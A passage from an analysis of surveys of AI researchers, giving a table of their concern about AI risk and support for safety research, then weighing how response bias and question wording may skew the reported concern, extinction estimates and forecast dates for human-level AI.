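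| Wants more or much more AI safety research | 72% | 63% | 56% | 46% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% | 36% | 30% | 22% |
| Most optimistic with a slower pace of development | 34% | 26% | 20% | 15% |

It is unclear whether the surveys overstate or understate concern. People interested in AI's effects on society may be more willing to respond, which would overstate it, but the surveys don't sample authors at ethics conferences, which may understate it. This uncertainty hardly affects the claim that most researchers are concerned, since concern about misinformation and manipulation would still be widespread even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. Majority support for more safety research is also fairly secure, because supporters would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to respond for true support to be only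 half.

The extinction estimates are probably somewhat too high to represent the views of all the researchers invited. People interested in the subject are more likely to take part and tend to give higher estimates, and most of those known to have refused because of their opinions are critics of the focus on extinction. The low response rate among people who studied in Asia lowers the estimates, but only slightly. This judgement is tentative because nobody has measured the opinions of a representative group of nonrespondents. The same estimates could be too low for researchers at frontier companies.

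The evidence doesn't strongly favour the view that the forecast dates are too early or the view that they are too late. People who enjoy thinking about the future of AI may expect faster progress and answer more often, which would make the published dates too early. But the surveys have too few people who studied in Asia and too few frontier researchers. Both groups probably expect faster progress than most, so underrepresenting them would make the dates too late. Wording has a much larger effect than any of these. Portfolio reports that respondents in the 2024 wave gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042 but an even chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years later, although the two milestones are similar.

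Opinions may also have changed in the 21 months between the latest wave and its publication. If researchers became more concerned during 2026, the results could understate their current concern, even if selection effects inflated the estimates at the time of the survey.
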